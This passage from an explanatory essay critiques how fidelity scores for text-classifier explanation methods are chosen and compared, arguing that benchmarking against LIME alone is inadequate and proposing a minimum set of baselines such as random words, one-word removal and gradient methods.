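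These counts record the direction of each change but not its size, and most changes were small. The average gain was 0.013 or 0.020, depending on the training method, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. Accuracy on the science questions also rose by 6 to 8 points on average, so some of the shared improvement may come from a more capable model rather than from reasoning that better reflects how the model reaches its answers. Sun and colleagues say they measured whether the scores agree under training, not whether any of them is valid.

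Two scores for self-explanations agreed much less in a study from August 2026. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied both to explanations from four models on six datasets. The first score averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model wrote about it
- whether the model changes its prediction when the explanation is rewritten to support another answer
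- whether the model notices that it lacks information once the key words are gone from the input.

The second score passes an explanation if the model switches to another answer after a small edit makes the explanation support that answer, and fails it otherwise. Both scores involve rewriting the explanation, but on average they gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations.

The choice of cut-off probably contributed to this figure. To turn the first score into a yes or no, Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. If, for example, 60 percent of explanations passed on the second score, at least 35 percent of the labels would conflict, even if every explanation in the top quarter also passed on the second score. If the two scores were unrelated, 55 percent would conflict. The result is good evidence that the labels are not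 interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the scores measure unrelated things.

The choice of score still had large practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues put six explained examples in a model's prompt and tested it on school mathematics problems. For Mistral 7B, choosing the examples whose explanations ranked highest on the first score lowered accuracy by 5.7 points compared with random selection, while choosing them by the second score lowered it by 40.5 points. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the two choices raised accuracy by 35.0 and 37.1 points. These results measure how useful the explanations are as examples, so they do not show which score measures fidelity better.

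### Choosing by use or by known cases

Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a score that suits how the explanation will be used. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk between the two applicants among factors such as credit history, then selects the factors with the largest shares.

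The notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, and should help that person qualify, so the best reference applicant is someone who only just qualified. One of the official examples for lenders also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allowed for this choice, but their illustration used a much stronger applicant.

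Knowing how an explanation will be used does not settle what to do when factors interact. Suppose that late payments raise an applicant's risk score by 3 and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5, while a short credit history and high use of available credit raise it by 4, but only in combination. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

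Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one then changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open.

Another weakness of choosing a score by use is that almost any score suits some use. A company that has already seen its results could pick the score on which its explanations do best and then describe a use to match. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to report and explain their choices. Requiring evaluators to commit to a score before they run the tests would help more.

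The alternative is to keep looking for a score that performs best on known cases. Such tests can expose a bad score even when it seems to suit a use. For example, replacing reasoning with dots favoured the false explanation 72 percent of the time for Gemma on the facts, and no lender or doctor wants a score that does that. But known cases cannot identify one best score for every purpose. In the example with four features, we can work out the effect of removing or keeping any highlighted pair, yet each of the three scores ranks a different explanation highest. Knowing more about that model would not resolve the conflict, because the scores measure different properties of it.

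The two approaches therefore work best in sequence. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on applicants' gender should first choose a score that tests dependence, such as comprehensiveness. A good sufficiency score would not rule out gender as a second influence. The auditor can then try the chosen score on a similar model with a planted gender cue and check that it ranks explanations that name the cue above those that omit it. If two ways of deleting words still give different results, the auditor should report the gap as measurement uncertainty, because both test the same claim.

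## Whether a comparison with LIME alone is an adequate test

A fidelity score means little without other methods' scores on the same model and texts. Many researchers who propose an explanation method compare it with LIME, and some compare it with nothing else. They present a better score than LIME's as evidence that the new method works.

### How researchers use LIME as a yardstick

Knab and colleagues survey 48 variants of LIME, which change how it alters the input, which surrogate model it fits, or some other step. About half have no public code. Knab and colleagues see this as one reason why many papers start from a known fault in LIME and then compare the repaired version only with the standard one. Researchers who do include an earlier variant often pick S-LIME or BayLIME, because both have public code.

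The survey also criticises many researchers for choosing scores that confirm their claims. It doesn't name or count the papers, so "many" is the surveyors' judgement. It covers only variants of LIME, though Danilevsky and colleagues had already called LIME a frequently used comparison method in their 2020 survey of language work.

In a typical test, *TT-XAI* (2025) compares standard LIME with a version for clinical texts that alters only keywords and medical terms. It deletes each method's top-ranked words step by step from 20 correctly classified texts and measures the area under the curve of the predicted probability, where lower is better. The new version scored 0.668 and standard LIME 0.742. Without a score for words deleted at random, a reader cannot tell whether 0.668 is good.

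Some researchers treat agreement with LIME as support for a method. In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to a network whose filters pick out short word sequences. They plotted their word scores beside LIME's for two sentences, found almost the same distribution, and cited the match in their abstract and conclusion. But they also wrote that LIME's fidelity to a model's inner workings can be questioned.

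One of the two sentences was "any grandmother can make a roasted chicken better than this one". LIME gave "can" a small score, although none of the network's filters had selected that word. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze count this difference in their method's favour, so both agreement and disagreement with LIME are taken as support for it. LIME's score for "can" may not be a mistake. LIME makes altered copies of the sentence by deleting words, and the filters may select "can" when other words are missing. The score would then correctly describe the network's behaviour on the altered copies, while the other method describes its behaviour on the original sentence.

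### What a win over LIME leaves open

One argument against relying on LIME alone is that LIME is another explanation method, not a ground truth. Two methods can agree because both are right or because they make the same mistake. A method more accurate than LIME would have to disagree with it somewhere.

Beating LIME also shows only how a method ranks, not how faithful its explanations are. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to fill the gaps in LIME's altered copies with fluent text. They tested BERT classifiers on 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets, and compared the word scores with human marks. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

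| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | HateXplain (abusive posts) | CoLA (faulty sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The paper reports gains over LIME of 34 to 135 percent. The largest gain is on CoLA, where LIME-LLM's score of 0.598 is not far above chance and only 10 percent above SHAP's. If Mihaila and colleagues had reported only the comparison with LIME and left out the several other methods they tested, the 135 percent gain would have looked like a breakthrough.

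LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA is suspiciously low. Mihaila and colleagues explain it by saying that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar, but a method without any signal should score about 0.5. A score of 0.255 means that LIME usually ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, which is better than LIME-LLM. LIME's word scores may have referred to the opposite label. On SST-2, where the test set had equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such an error would largely cancel out and leave LIME near 0.5, as observed. Only a rerun could confirm this explanation.

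Whether a method beats LIME may also depend on how the researcher ran LIME. The LIME-LLM paper gives the default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 0.25, so it is unclear which the test used. The number of altered copies of the text also matters, as the QUACKIE tests showed.

The choice of score can also decide which method wins. For one sentence, LIME came last of four methods on sufficiency but first on the flip fraction. The LIME-LLM paper describes its results as fidelity, but they measure agreement with people. Mihaila and colleagues also tuned their prompts on examples with marked words, so the results may partly reflect the language model's prediction of which words people would mark.

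A comparison with LIME alone leaves out methods that may be stronger or simpler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives the review "slow start but a superb and moving finale" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting "superb" lowers this to 0.52, deleting "moving" to 0.66, and deleting "finale" to 0.81, while deleting any other word changes it little. Each explanation method highlights two words and is scored on comprehensiveness, the fall in probability when both are deleted.

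| Method | Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, on average | – | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| LIME with 50 copies | moving, finale | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| New method | superb, finale | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Deleting one word at a time | superb, moving | 0.22 | 0.68 |

A paper that reported only the middle two rows could claim that the new method beats LIME by 56 percent. But deleting each word in turn does better than the new method, and it takes only nine runs of the classifier, one for the full review and one for each of its eight words. If LIME with 5,000 copies also selected "superb" and "moving", the new method would do worse than LIME too.

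*Noiser* (2025), which introduces an explanation method for language models, reports a similar reversal. The new method had a higher fidelity score than LIME, SHAP, one-word removal and three gradient-based methods, which all scored about the same. But one-word removal beat the new method by 5 percent on another test, which measured how often a second model could recover the answer from the top-ranked half of the words.

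### A claimed advantage that did not hold up

In the invented example, the score favours one-word removal because both work by deleting words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, showed how much this kind of bias can matter. They re-tested input marginalization, which Kim, Yi and colleagues had proposed in 2020 as an improvement on one-word removal. Instead of deleting a word, the method asks BERT for replacements and averages the classifier's output over them:

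score of a word = L(f(x)) − L(Σ p(w) · f(x with w in its place)).

Here f is the probability of the label, p(w) is the probability that BERT gives to the replacement w, and L(q) = log₂(q/(1 − q)). The replacements were meant to avoid broken text. Kim, Yi and colleagues had reported numerical results for one dataset and one score, and that score also used BERT to replace the important words. The simpler methods in their comparison replaced a word with zeros or an "unknown" marker, and none deleted it.

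Pham and colleagues reproduced the published result, then added plain deletion both as a competing explanation method and as a way of scoring explanations. Both scores measure the area under the curve of the classifier's probability as the 20 percent of words ranked most important are taken out, so a lower score is better.

| Method | SST-2, words deleted | SST-2, words replaced | e-SNLI, words deleted | e-SNLI, words replaced |
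|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | **0.492** | 0.391 | **0.282** |
| Deleting one word at a time | **0.424** | 0.507 | **0.251** | 0.333 |

Each method does better than the other when the test alters the text in the same way as that method. Pham and colleagues therefore used four other measures, two of which involved retraining the classifier after deleting or replacing the top-ranked words. With 10 percent of words deleted, retrained classifiers were 74.6 percent accurate when one-word removal chose the words, 76.2 percent when input marginalization did, and 89.2 percent when the words were chosen at random, so both methods had found important words. The 1.6-point gap between the two methods was the only statistically significant difference between them in six comparisons. Six independent tests of equally good methods would produce at least one such difference about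 a quarter of the time, so the retraining results do not show that either method is better.

On the third measure, overlap with human marks, one-word removal had a higher F1 than input marginalization on all three datasets. The gap was small on review sentences (0.534 against 0.519) and large on the long texts of MultiRC (0.232 against 0.093). For the fourth measure, Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers. An explanation that depends on the classifier should then change. On SST-2, the scores changed sign 71 percent of the time for one-word removal and 62 percent for input marginalization.

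This lack of sensitivity follows from the formula. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement is nearly always "hot" itself. Suppose a classifier's probability is 0.95 with "hot" and 0.05 with any other word. The average is then 0.9997 × 0.95 + 0.0003 × 0.05 = 0.9497, almost the same as the original 0.95. The word therefore gets a score near zero even though the prediction depends on it.

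Replacing words did have some benefit within LIME. Deleting one word lowered accuracy on SST by only 3.5 points, so there was little damage to repair, but LIME's copies, which lack about half their words, lowered it by 16.4 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in these copies, the explanations were slightly but consistently better than LIME's on three retraining scores. They were no closer to the human marks, with an F1 of 0.557 against 0.568 for LIME.

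### In defence of LIME

Researchers have reasons for choosing LIME, since most readers know it and a shared comparison method could in principle connect separate studies. If method A beats LIME in one paper and method B loses to it in another, A should be better than B, but only if LIME itself performs about the same in both papers. On sentences from the same collection of film reviews, LIME agreed with human marks better than one-word removal did in *Double Trouble*, but barely beat chance in the LIME-LLM tests. The two papers used different marks and scores, and perhaps different settings, so comparisons with LIME in separate papers are weak evidence of which method is better.

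LIME also needs only a model's outputs. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes its continuing popularity to this and to its speed compared with exact Shapley values. Gradient-based methods need access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for many commercial models. They can also need a lot of memory, which is why Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on models with 7 billion or more weights. But one-word removal and SHAP also work from outputs alone, so this is a reason to include LIME, not to leave out every other method.

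A stronger defence of comparing with LIME alone is that LIME is often hard to beat. It usually had the highest comprehensiveness in ERASER, and it did well in Lu and Ma's comparison. Beating LIME in a fair comparison is therefore evidence for a method, but LIME's performance varies too much between models to assume that it is strong in a given test.

LIME is the right comparison when a researcher claims only to have repaired a fault in it. To test whether fluent copies improve LIME, for example, the researcher should change only the copies and compare the two versions, as Pham and colleagues did. A researcher who claims to have the best repair must also compare it with other repairs. Of the 48 variants in the survey by Knab and colleagues, 20 address instability, so a new method for reducing instability has 20 possible competitors, although some of them work only on images or tables. The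 researcher also has to check that the repair did not make the explanations worse in other ways, since a method that always highlighted the first three words of a text would be perfectly stable but useless.

### What fuller comparisons look like

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared LIME with removing one word at a time, estimated Shapley values, random scores and three gradient-based methods. These were the plain gradient, gradient × input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Each gradient-based method had two versions, one that averaged the numbers in a word's vector and one that took the vector's length.

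They explained three kinds of network: BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). The tasks were e-SNLI, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. They trained each network five times and measured five properties:

- **Agreement with people:** whether the method ranks human-marked words near the top.
- **Confidence:** how accurately the word scores predict the model's confidence in its label.
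- **Fidelity:** how quickly the model's performance falls as a tester hides 10, 20 and up to 100 percent of the words, most important first.
- **Consistency across models:** whether two trained copies of a network get similar explanations for a text when their internal activity is similar.
- **Consistency across texts:** whether two texts that produce similar activity in one network get similar explanations.

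The table shows the fidelity results, where lower is better. Each cell gives the scores for e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets, in that order. The gradient method is the version that uses vector length.

| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48.1 / 59.0 / 42.2 | 56.2 / 59.1 / 65.8 | 51.9 / 44.4 / 55.0 |
| One-word removal | 55.2 / 69.0 / 52.2 | 54.3 / 59.9 / 61.2 | 54.7 / 45.0 / 48.7 |
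| Shapley estimate | 56.1 / 65.8 / 53.0 | 51.8 / 59.7 / 64.7 | 51.1 / 44.1 / 54.0 |
| Gradient × input | 37.1 / 50.2 / 37.0 | 31.6 / 49.2 / 35.9 | 38.0 / 36.0 / 36.8 |

The gradient method beats LIME in all nine cases, usually by a wide margin. A new method could therefore beat LIME on any of these tasks and still be far behind an existing one. One-word removal beats LIME in three cases, two of them on the CNN.

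Random scores got 56.1, 49.3 and 56.5 on the three datasets, so LIME was no better than random in four of the nine cases, including all three for the CNN. This comparison is rough because the paper reports one random score per dataset rather than one per network. But it shows why a random baseline matters, since a method could beat LIME on the CNN without having found anything.

Atanasova and colleagues also rescaled the five properties and averaged them. Gradient-based methods came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset. LIME was the best of the other methods and had the top average in two combinations. For BERT on e-SNLI, one of those two, LIME averaged 0.809 and gradient × input 0.796, although the gradient method was clearly better on fidelity. An average can therefore hide a weakness in the property a user cares about most. LIME, one-word removal and the Shapley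 estimate were best at reflecting the model's confidence, which Atanasova and colleagues expected because all three measure changes in it.

Running so many comparisons takes effort, and software can reduce it. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, released a toolkit with eight explanation methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP and five based on gradients. It measures fidelity, agreement with human marks and simplicity. Its fidelity scores include "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which blank out random parts of a word's numerical representation instead of deleting the whole word. One measure of simplicity is the entropy of the word scores,

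complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the total importance that goes to word i. An explanation that puts everything on one word scores 0, and one that spreads importance evenly over ten words scores ln 10, or 2.30. The score takes no account of whether the chosen words are the right ones.

Dhaini and colleagues tried the toolkit on a film-review classifier. DeepLIFT did best on fidelity overall, integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP agreed most closely with people. A researcher who compared a new method only with LIME would have missed the best method on each of these properties. The toolkit's built-in list also lacks random scores and one-word removal, though users can extend it.

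### A minimum set of comparisons

Each weakness of a LIME-only test suggests an addition. For a paper that claims its method is generally good at explaining text classifiers, a reasonable minimum is:

| Comparison | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| Random words, in the same number | A score that any highlighting would achieve |
| Removing one word at a time | A complicated method that does no better than a simple one |
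| LIME, with its settings stated and several runs | A win over a badly run LIME |
| A gradient-based method that suits the network, if the weights are available | A method that beats LIME but not the strongest rival |
| An earlier repair of the same fault, if the method modifies LIME and code exists | A repair that someone has already made |

The two simplest methods to add to the comparison need little computation. Choosing words at random needs no calculation. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 words and punctuation marks, so removing one word at a time takes about 775 runs of the model for each review, less than a sixth of the 5,000 that LIME uses by default.

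The measures should be chosen as carefully as the methods being compared. A study should use at least two fidelity scores that are based on different changes to the text, such as deleting words and replacing them, so that no method wins only because it resembles the test. Planting a cue in the same kind of network adds a check that depends on neither score. Researchers who say their explanations look sensible should add human marks, and those who say the explanations help people should test this by giving people a task.

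Comparing a method with many others does not make up for testing it on too few texts. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its methods with LIME, one-word removal and three others on six language models. This is a good selection, but one set of results covers only seven prompts, so a single unusual prompt can change how the methods rank.

A new method can be useful without winning every comparison. If it scored slightly lower than one-word removal on fidelity but needed one run of the model instead of 775, someone with millions of reviews to explain might still prefer it. They can make that choice only if the researcher reports both results.
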